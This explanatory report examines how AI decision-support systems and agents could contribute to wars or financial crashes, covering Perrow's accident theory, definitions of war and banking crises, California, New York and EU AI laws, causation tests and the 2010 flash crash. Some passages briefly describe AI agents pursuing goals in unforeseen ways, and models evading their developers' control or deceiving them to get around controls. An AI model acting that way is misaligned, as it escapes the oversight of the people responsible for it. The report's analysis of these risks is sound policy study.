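# Preventing AI systems from causing wars or economic crashes: definitions, safeguards and warning signs

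## In what ways could an AI system contribute to a war or an economic crash?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, such as reading a report, recognising a vehicle in a photograph or choosing when to sell a share. Armed forces now use it when preparing strikes and troop movements, and financial firms use it when preparing loans and trades. An AI system can therefore contribute to a war or an economic crash even if nobody built it for that purpose. It may supply false information or take a step that nobody approved, or many systems may make the same move at once. People can also use AI to cause such harm on purpose.

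### The systems and their uses

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions, analyse and plan in words. It builds its output piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far, so a false statement can be as fluent as a true one. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on language models. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision, which a person still makes. It may contain a language model, alongside image recognition, maps and ordinary databases.

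An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with little human direction. Typically, a person sets a goal, a language model proposes a step, and other software executes it (a search, a piece of code, a payment order). The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. An agent may act on an error before anyone checks, whereas a decision-support system leaves the final action to a person, who may catch the error.

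The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US government, is a very large decision-support system. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes how it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. US defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, an average of about one every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so this rate does not show how long anyone examined each target, but it gives an idea of how quickly people now have to check the software's output. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

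The US military uses a separate platform, GenAI.mil, for office work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to give its staff commercial language models. On 23 September 2026, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from a senior official. The number of people who use a platform in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it, so one of the two counts is out of date or measures something other than people. Either count would mean that use is widespread. Staff have also built some 100,000 agents on the platform, and the Pentagon plans to put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

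Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot how militaries could use language models and assessed its answers in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*. The plausible uses were close to ordinary desk work: summarising manuals and mission reports, drafting situation reports, translating messages and sorting intelligence. Copilot summarised documents well, but when asked the same question on another day, it gave a different list of uses for no apparent reason. Johansson and Riihonen saw this inconsistency as a serious obstacle in military work. Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so its failures are a poor guide to those of 2026 models. More recently, at an event on 6 November 2026, the head of a Pentagon AI task force described an agent that cut one of the 101st Airborne Division's cyber workflows from 100 hours to 15, according to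 MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The 85 hours saved presumably included some drudgery, but they may also have included time in which a person would have noticed a mistake.

Finance began to automate much earlier. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history into algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance. Programs first followed narrow rules, then made predictions from data, and now AI systems are beginning to take part in every step from gathering information to executing an order. Simple trading programs were already involved in the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

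AI agents are newer. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by TechCentral (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were adopting agents, including 29% who were running pilots and 23% who had gone further. They typically used agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work rather than trading. Gong describes autonomous trading agents as moving from prototype to early deployment, and expects AI agents to work mostly under supervision and within set limits in the near term. If that is right, most of the danger from AI agents in markets is still to come, while military decision-support systems are already used in combat.

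### Four routes to harm

An AI system can misinform decision-makers. If a language model misreads a document or invents a detail, and an analyst copies the result into a report, the error looks like any other finding to the commander or risk manager who reads it. In 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to a CNN account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

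An AI system that people have authorised to act can also cause harm, even without false information, by pursuing its goal in a way its owner did not foresee. For instance, a bank's agent told to keep daily losses under a limit might sell an entire holding into a falling market within seconds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, warned in guidance of 15 October 2026 that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported. The FSB also noted that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Tests before launch may therefore miss abilities that an agent gains later.

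Many AI systems could also cause harm by acting alike, even if each behaves sensibly on its own terms. If hundreds of funds rent the same model and feed it the same news, one headline may lead them all to sell the same bonds in the same minute, with hardly anyone left to buy. Regulators call this correlated behaviour, and Gong attributes it to a lack of variety among models and to dependence on a few suppliers. In a less obvious military example, two rival states could rely on similar software that classifies the same ambiguous manoeuvre as preparation for an attack.

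Finally, people can use AI to provoke a conflict or carry out an attack. A group that wanted a war could forge a video of a head of state announcing a strike. Among deliberate misuses of AI in finance, the FSB worries most about cyber attacks, which it expects some advanced models to make faster and larger.

These routes can combine. The forged video might enter an intelligence summary as fact, and trading agents at many firms might sell on the same false news before anyone had checked it. The routes still deserve separate treatment, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A more accurate model would misinform people less often, but if every bank used it, the banks would behave more alike.

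### Why study wars and crashes together?

Wars and economic crashes build up in a similar way. Each participant acts on a guess about what the others will do, and each action changes what the others see. They differ in who takes part and what is lost. A few governments decide on war, often over weeks or months, and people die, whereas a crash involves millions of investors and the first loss is money.

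In a conflict, this can lead to escalation, a move that raises the conflict's intensity or scope. For example, one state might put its air defences on alert as a precaution. Its rival interprets the alert as preparation for an attack and disperses its missiles, which the first state then sees as evidence that its fear was justified.

The financial version needs three more terms. Liquidity is how easily a holder can sell an asset quickly without pushing its price down. Leverage is using borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. Forced selling happens when a lender's limit, a regulation or a shortage of cash makes a holder sell at any price.

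Suppose a fund uses $10 million of its own money and $90 million in loans to buy $100 million of bonds. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund holds $95 million in bonds but still owes $90 million, so its own stake has halved to $5 million. Its lenders cap its holdings at ten times its stake. That cap is now $50 million, so the fund must sell $45 million of bonds. When there are few buyers, those sales lower the price further, and other funds reach their own limits.

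In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gives a general account of how small failures grow into large ones. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and he applies it to weapon systems and banking as well as reactors. Two conditions must be present, complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators do not at first understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with little delay or slack. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) describes a tightly coupled process as one that, once started, must finish within a certain time.

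When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, two or more small failures can combine, defeat the safeguards and spread through the whole system. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he calls it "normal" because the system's design makes it inevitable, even though it is rare. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failure spreads but everybody can see what is failing. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

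Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four by itself. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the others had missed.

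Several features that Perrow lists under his two conditions have close parallels in military crises and markets. The parallels in this table are illustrations and are not Perrow's own.

| Perrow's feature | In a military crisis | In a market |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect information | Officers infer an enemy's intentions from radar tracks and intercepted messages | Traders infer other firms' troubles from prices |
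| Feedback loops | One side's alert gives the other a reason to raise its own | Falling prices force sales, which lower prices |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several functions, so its failure hits them all) | Several headquarters rely on one data feed | Many firms rent one model or data service |
| No room for delay | A missile's flight time leaves minutes for a decision | Lenders demand cash the same day |
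| Little slack | Few spare forces, few open channels to the other side | Thin reserves of cash and capital |

AI can strengthen both conditions. It adds connections that are hard to see, for example when several staffs believe they reached a conclusion independently but all consulted the same model. It also removes pauses, because analysis that once took a team a week now takes an afternoon. Gong similarly argues that AI's effect on the whole financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them.

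Perrow saw no easy solution to a dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. They need central control because there is no time to consult, but they also need decisions made on the spot, because only the people close to a strange failure can make sense of it. An organisation that hands its fast decisions to AI gains speed but may lose the people who would have noticed that something was odd. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good, because they can also interact with other parts of the system. This is a reason to be cautious about having one AI system check another.

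Perrow himself disputed that his theory explains the global financial crisis of 2008. *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, an essay in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, explains the crisis as a system accident, in which trouble in a small corner of the mortgage market brought down banks on two continents. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), Perrow accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but he blamed key people who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society. Safety researchers have also criticized the theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which draws many of its examples from aerospace, proposes a different systems approach to avoid the theory's limitations.

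Perrow's objection also applies to AI. If a bank deploys an agent that its own engineers consider unreliable, the complexity of the market is a poor excuse for the resulting harm. Governments, too, often go to war deliberately. The theory of system accidents is most useful for explaining errors and correlated behaviour, where nobody intends the outcome, and much less useful for explaining deliberate attacks or risks taken knowingly.

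Dangerous failures often pass without disaster because a disaster also depends on other conditions. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the other conditions, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning, were missing. An AI error may likewise need a tense border or a weak banking system before it does great harm, so a run of harmless errors is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

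### How AI can lower the same risks

Johansson and Riihonen discuss using language models in negotiation training, where the model plays the other side and reacts to different tactics. Officers who had practised this way might be better at de-escalating a real crisis with a rival. In finance, AI can help banks notice cyber attacks early, and the FSB lists a weaker ability to detect such threats among the risks of *not* adopting AI. The evidence for either benefit is still modest. The idea of negotiation training came from Copilot, whose answers to further questions included the caveats that language models also produce nonsense and struggle with complex scenarios. The FSB's point is a regulator's judgement and isn't based on a measured reduction in crises.

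## What counts as a war, and what counts as an economic crash?

Neither "war" nor "economic crash" has one agreed meaning. Researchers comparing conflicts across decades need a minimum number of deaths to define a war, while a government under attack needs to know whether it may lawfully use force in response. The same naval clash can therefore be an armed conflict in law but too small to appear in a conflict database. The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union add their own definitions, which leave out most of the ways AI could contribute to a war or a crash.

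### How researchers count wars

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) collects data on organised violence worldwide. It records an armed conflict when a government and an opponent use armed force over who governs a state or who holds a territory, and at least 25 people die in the fighting in one calendar year. UCDP classes the conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Thirteen conflicts reached that level in 2025, the most since 1992, according to Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states*.

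UCDP includes civilians who die in crossfire or bombing, and its coders leave out deaths they cannot verify. Because it counts deaths by calendar year, if two navies fought in December and again in January, with 20 deaths each time, neither year would reach the 25-death threshold, although 40 people had died within weeks. UCDP also requires an incompatibility over territory or government, so if two states with no such quarrel exchanged fire because of a false alarm, the deaths might not fit its definition.

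The Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer began in the United States in the 1960s, also sets its threshold for war at 1,000 battle deaths, but it counts only combatants in wars between states. According to the *HCD codebook*, a manual for another conflict dataset, earlier editions added up the deaths over a whole interstate war but used a yearly count for wars against opponents outside the state system. On the usual count, just over 900 people died in the Falklands War of 1982, so a strict threshold of 1,000 would exclude it, even though almost everybody calls it a war. The project also lists militarised disputes between states, including those in which no one died, according to Our World in Data's *Counting conflict deaths*. That list is probably more useful than the list of wars for anyone trying to stop escalation early.

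### What the law calls force, attack and armed conflict

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that a "mere frontier incident" is not one. The US government has long disagreed, and maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough. A government that loses a ship to another navy's mistake could therefore claim, with some legal support, that it may strike back.

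The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians once fighting has begun. They apply to declared war and to "any other armed conflict" between states that have joined them, even if one side denies that it is at war, and they set no minimum number of deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that any use of armed force between states is enough, though some governments and scholars would require a certain intensity. The low threshold suits the Conventions' purpose, because a captured sailor needs protection on the first day. The threshold is higher for fighting that involves rebel groups, where courts look for prolonged violence and an organised group.

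### Flash crashes, market crashes, banking crises and recessions

"Economic crash" can refer to four events. In a flash crash, prices fall very fast and largely recover within minutes or hours. In a market crash, they fall steeply and stay down for weeks or longer. There is no official threshold, but investors often use a fall of 20%. In a banking crisis, losses or withdrawals cause many banks to fail or need rescuing. A recession is a broad decline in production, income and employment. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, requires a significant decline across the economy that lasts more than a few months.

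A market crash, a banking crisis or a recession does not always lead to the others. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, yet the next US recession did not begin until 1990. The recession of early 2020 began with a pandemic, and US banks came through it largely intact. In 2008, all three occurred together.

For banking crises, many economists rely on the database that Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia built at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to compare the costs of crises and the policies that governments used against them. The 2020 edition lists 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017. Two conditions must hold. The banking system must show serious distress, such as runs, large losses or closures, and the government must intervene heavily in response. Intervention is heavy if it includes at least three of these six measures:

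- freezing deposits or closing banks temporarily
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3% of a year's national output on restructuring banks
- lending banks large amounts of emergency cash, equal to at least 5% of their deposits and foreign debts
- guaranteeing banks' debts on a large scale
- buying assets from banks worth at least 5% of national output.

Because the test depends on what the government did, a cautious government and a generous one could face the same losses and be classified differently. Laeven and Valencia allow for this by treating very severe losses as sufficient on their own, for instance when banks holding a fifth of the banking system's assets close.

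Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong tried to reduce the dependence on policy and hindsight in *Banking Crises Without Panics* (2021). They collected returns on bank shares in 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, looked for falls of at least 30% in a year, and checked those falls against historical accounts of bank failures and panics. The historical check matters because share prices can fall for reasons that have little to do with a bank's health. They found that large falls in bank shares preceded weaker lending and output even when depositors never panicked. When panics did happen, bank shares had usually fallen first.

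Regulators needed a definition they could apply before a crash happened. In 2009 the FSB, the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, advised the G20 governments on how to recognise firms and markets whose failure would endanger everyone else. They defined systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs. Under this definition, a one-day crash that doesn't affect lending or employment matters less than a less visible failure of the payment system.

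### The thresholds in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law applies to about five to eight companies. They must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term largely determines what they have to look for.

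The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two harms: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
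- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list of acts narrows the law more than the numbers do. It does not cover a model that misreads a radar track and so helps to start a war that kills thousands, or a trading agent that sells within its authorised limits, even if the sale crashes the market.

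The definition also excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government", which would cover most uses by the US armed forces. The exception would not cover an unlawful strike or a foreign navy's use of the model, but either would meet the definition only if it involved one of the listed acts. The statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a Pentagon contract could override some of the developer's duties.

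A separate clause states that a loss in the value of equity (shares) is not damage to or loss of property. Without this exception, an ordinary 1% fall in a $60 trillion stock market could count as a loss of $600 billion, 600 times the threshold, even though the loss is only on paper. But the clause also excludes the losses that Baron, Verner and Xiong use to identify a banking crisis. It does not mention bonds, houses or bank deposits, so a court might have to decide whether a fall in their value is a loss of property.

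New York's original bill for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different threshold. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces critical harm with California's "catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, the same listed acts and the same exceptions for federal activity and share values.

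### The European Union's two terms

The EU's AI Act has no such numbers. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
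- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough for an incident to qualify as serious, but a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible, which excludes a great deal. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a disruption of economic activity as serious, but its examples of irreversible disruption include destroyed equipment and financial transaction records that can't be reconstructed. An exchange that closes for a day and reopens with its records complete would not qualify. For property, the draft's criteria are whether the owner can still use it as intended and whether the damage is at least 5% of the purchase price. These criteria suit a machine better than a portfolio of bonds.

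The Act's other term, "systemic risk", has a different meaning from the one regulators gave it in 2009. In the Act, it refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU's internal market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, mentions disruption of critical sectors and harm to "public and economic security". A financial crisis could fit that description. But if a thousand banks used the same mediocre model and all sold at once, a financial regulator would consider the danger systemic while an AI regulator might not, because it would not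 depend on advanced capabilities.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, reflects the narrower reading. The experts who led the drafting had expected only 5 to 15 companies to be subject to the duties on systemic risk, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of how a company might comply, includes economic security among them. A developer therefore has some choice in how seriously it studies the danger of a financial crisis.

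The Act mostly excludes military systems. Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems to the extent that people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exempts a targeting system made for an army, but having an army as a customer is not enough to exempt a commercial language model. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* bases the exemption on the member states' responsibility for defence and on the public international law that already governs it. That law includes the Charter and the Geneva Conventions, which predate AI and do not mention it.

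### Four events tested against the definitions

Four invented cases show the differences. In the first, a navy's decision-support system labels a foreign patrol boat as an attacker, the captain opens fire and ten sailors die. In the market case, trading agents at several firms sell on the same false headline, and share prices drop 8% but recover within an hour. In the bank case, fraudsters use a language model to write rumours about a medium-sized bank. Depositors withdraw so much in two days that the bank closes, but other banks stay open. In the last case, companies in many industries cut spending because the same AI forecasting service was too pessimistic, and output falls for a year, but no banks fail. A dash means that the definition concerns a different kind of event.

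| Definition | Naval clash, 10 deaths | One-hour market fall | Run on one bank | Year-long recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP, armed conflict | No, unless more deaths that year bring the total to 25 | – | – | – |
| UCDP and Correlates of War, war | No | – | – | – |
| UN Charter | Use of force; "armed attack" open to dispute | – | – | – |
| Geneva Conventions, armed conflict | Yes, on the Red Cross's reading | – | – | – |
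| Laeven and Valencia, systemic banking crisis | – | No | No, unless distress spreads and the state intervenes heavily | No |
| Baron, Verner and Xiong, fall in bank shares | – | No | No, unless bank shares as a group lose 30% | No, unless bank shares as a group lose 30% |
| FSB, IMF and BIS, systemic risk | – | Only if it could have harmed the real economy | Yes, if the run could have spread | No, because it began outside finance |
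| National Bureau of Economic Research, recession | – | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | No listed act | No listed act; share losses excluded | No listed act by the model | No listed act; no single incident |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Military system exempt | No, reversible | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Military system exempt | Only if specific to the most advanced models | Only if specific to the most advanced models | Only if specific to the most advanced models |

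Small changes would alter some of the answers. A modern destroyer can cost more than $1 billion, so a clash that sank one could pass the American dollar threshold with only ten deaths, although it would still not qualify without a listed act. If an unsupervised agent had broken into the bank and stolen more than $1 billion from its depositors, the theft would fit both American laws.

As written, the three AI laws leave four large gaps: bad advice from military software, losses on shares, many ordinary models selling at once, and slow damage to the economy that no single incident explains. Other laws still apply in these gaps. A captain remains bound by the laws of war and a trading firm by market rules, whether or not they used AI. But those rules do not require an AI developer to look for the danger before it sells the model.

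### Why a threshold of harm is a late trigger

Most definitions in the table describe a harm that has already happened. UCDP cannot record an armed conflict before the 25th death. A crisis is well under way by the time a government has taken three of Laeven and Valencia's six measures. The National Bureau of Economic Research announced in December 2008 that a US recession had begun in December 2007. Historical records should wait for good data, but a safeguard that waited for the same evidence would start working after the damage was done.

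The definition of "catastrophic risk" in California and New York is better designed in this respect, because it covers harm that a developer can foresee. The 50 deaths indicate how bad the outcome would have to be, and the developer must consider them before release. The weakness is that nobody can confidently calculate whether a model's errors would contribute to a war. The two states also require developers to report any "critical safety incident", but that definition depends more on harm that has already happened. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, qualifies even without harm if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

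The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm. The draft guidance cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's distinction between an AI incident, which causes harm, and an AI hazard, which could have. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 after a chatbot misidentified its cargo was a hazard. It killed nobody, so it meets none of the thresholds above, but it revealed a weakness while there was still time to correct it. Evidence can also be lost if companies wait for harm before collecting it. The Code of Practice asks them to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident.

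Earlier triggers are available. UCDP separately records the first use of armed force in a conflict, which may be a symbolic attack without casualties, and a regulator can follow bank shares daily. But earlier triggers cause more false alarms, because most militarised disputes never become wars and most falls in bank shares do not end in a crisis. They are therefore better suited to small, reversible responses, such as a phone call to the other navy or a pause in an agent's trading, than to drastic ones.

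## When can a war or crash be said to be caused by AI?

The laws in California and New York apply to models that could "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. An investigator needs a test of causation to decide afterwards whether a model contributed. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several tests, which can lead to different conclusions about the same event.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented naval clash over a mislabelled patrol boat, the decision-support system's label is a cause if the captain would have held fire without it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, the but-for test is the most widely used in law, but critics say it includes too much, too little or both.

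The but-for test counts too many things as causes, because every harm has countless necessary conditions. The clash would not have happened if the boat's engine had failed that morning, or if nobody had invented radar. The test also misses causes when either of two would have been enough. In the standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither counts as a cause. Similarly, if two AI systems both mislabelled the patrol boat and the captain would have fired on either warning, neither system would count as a cause.

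### A necessary element of a sufficient set

*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes a remedy that the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", an investigator looks for a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the harm. Any condition that the set needs in order to be enough is a cause. The first fire, dry timber and a steady wind were enough to burn the house, but the timber and wind alone were not. The first fire is therefore a cause and, by the same reasoning, so is the second.

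The NESS test works well for correlated behaviour. Suppose ten trading agents each sell $1 billion of bonds, and sales of $7 billion are enough to make the market collapse. If any one agent had not sold, the other nine would still have sold $9 billion, so none of them passes the but-for test. But each agent belongs to a group of seven whose sales were just enough, so all ten are causes under NESS.

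In practice, nobody knows the breaking point is $7 billion, and without that number an investigator can't tell which sets of sales were sufficient. The test also doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. A fund that sold $1 million could count as a cause alongside one that sold $1 billion, if the other sales in some set fell just short of the breaking point. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) puts Wright's test into formal terms and adds the condition that a cause must make a difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. This makes the definition more precise but doesn't supply the missing facts about a particular war or market.

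### The probabilistic test

Under the probabilistic test, AI contributes to wars if it makes them more likely. The excess fraction expresses how large that contribution is:

(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub>

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the risk without AI and p<sub>1</sub> the risk with it. If AI raises the yearly risk of a war from 1% to 1.5%, the excess fraction is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or one third. Over 1,000 imagined years, a war would occur in about 10 years without AI and about 15 with it, so 5 of the 15 are extra.

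The excess fraction does not identify which five wars were extra. It can also understate AI's part, because AI might prevent some wars and cause others. If it prevented 3 of the original 10 and caused 8 new ones, the total would still be 15, but AI would have caused more than half of them. Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not the cause, so some have looked for a doubling of risk, which gives an excess fraction of one half. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would not meet that standard, although most governments would presumably want to prevent it.

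Neither p<sub>0</sub> nor p<sub>1</sub> can be observed for a single war. The war happened once, in a world with AI, and nobody can rerun that year without it. Even for the year with AI, we know only that a war occurred, which is compatible with a prior risk of 1% or 50%. Medical researchers can estimate such risks by comparing thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers. For wars, telling a yearly risk of 1% from one of 1.5% by the usual statistical standards would take more than 7,000 years of observation with AI and as many without it. Researchers could get more data by pooling many pairs of rival states, but the pairs differ, and one war can involve several of them. In practice, both probabilities have to come from models or expert judgement.

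The result also depends on what "without AI" means. If human analysts would have done the same work, p<sub>0</sub> must include their mistakes.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a good test case because investigators had records of every trade and still disagreed about the cause. It centred on the E-mini, a futures contract then worth roughly $50,000, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold large positions for long.

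Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). The sequence below follows its summary, as reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Times are US Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:30 p.m. | Worries about Greek debt push shares down. Buy orders for the E-mini shrink from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion |
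| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. Buy orders are below 1% of their morning level |
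| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear from many individual shares, and some trade at a cent or at $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes while prices are rising |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The selling program was far simpler than a modern AI agent. It followed a fixed rule to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand.

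By the end, almost no buyers were left. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the sale of just 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after sharp price moves so that staff could check whether the prices were errors. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely. Each firm's caution made sense, but the combined cutbacks and withdrawals removed most of the buyers. The only quotes left for some sell orders were placeholders, which firms posted at absurd prices to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The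 Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

### Three explanations of one crash

The CFTC and SEC staff focused on the large sell order and concluded that, in a stressed market, executing such an order automatically can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores price. They did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that it was widely believed to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

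In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME Group objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% while it was running. But volume is a poor measure because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling to reduce their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The program alone sold about 35,000, so without it the gap might not have existed. This is fairly good evidence that the order passes the but-for test, but not proof, because other traders might also have acted differently without the order.

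In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the traders on the other side of those sales. They used account-level records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to compare the crash with the three days before it. High-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the earlier days, but slower intermediaries, which the paper calls market makers, changed their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. On this account, the crash happened because the firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers could not or would not take on enough risk.

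In a 2014 draft of the same study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". These traders tended to take the last buy orders at a given price just before it fell. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 55% of the aggressive selling immediately before a price drop, compared with 34% of aggressive selling overall. This does little harm in a calm market, but it can speed up a fall when buyers are scarce. The study and the official report agree partly because Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC and the report drew on an early version of his team's analysis.

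In April 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, of contributing to the crash. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders, intending to cancel them. His program kept several very large sell orders visible, but far enough from the current price that they would rarely be filled. The CFTC (2015) alleged that these orders put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the sharp drop.

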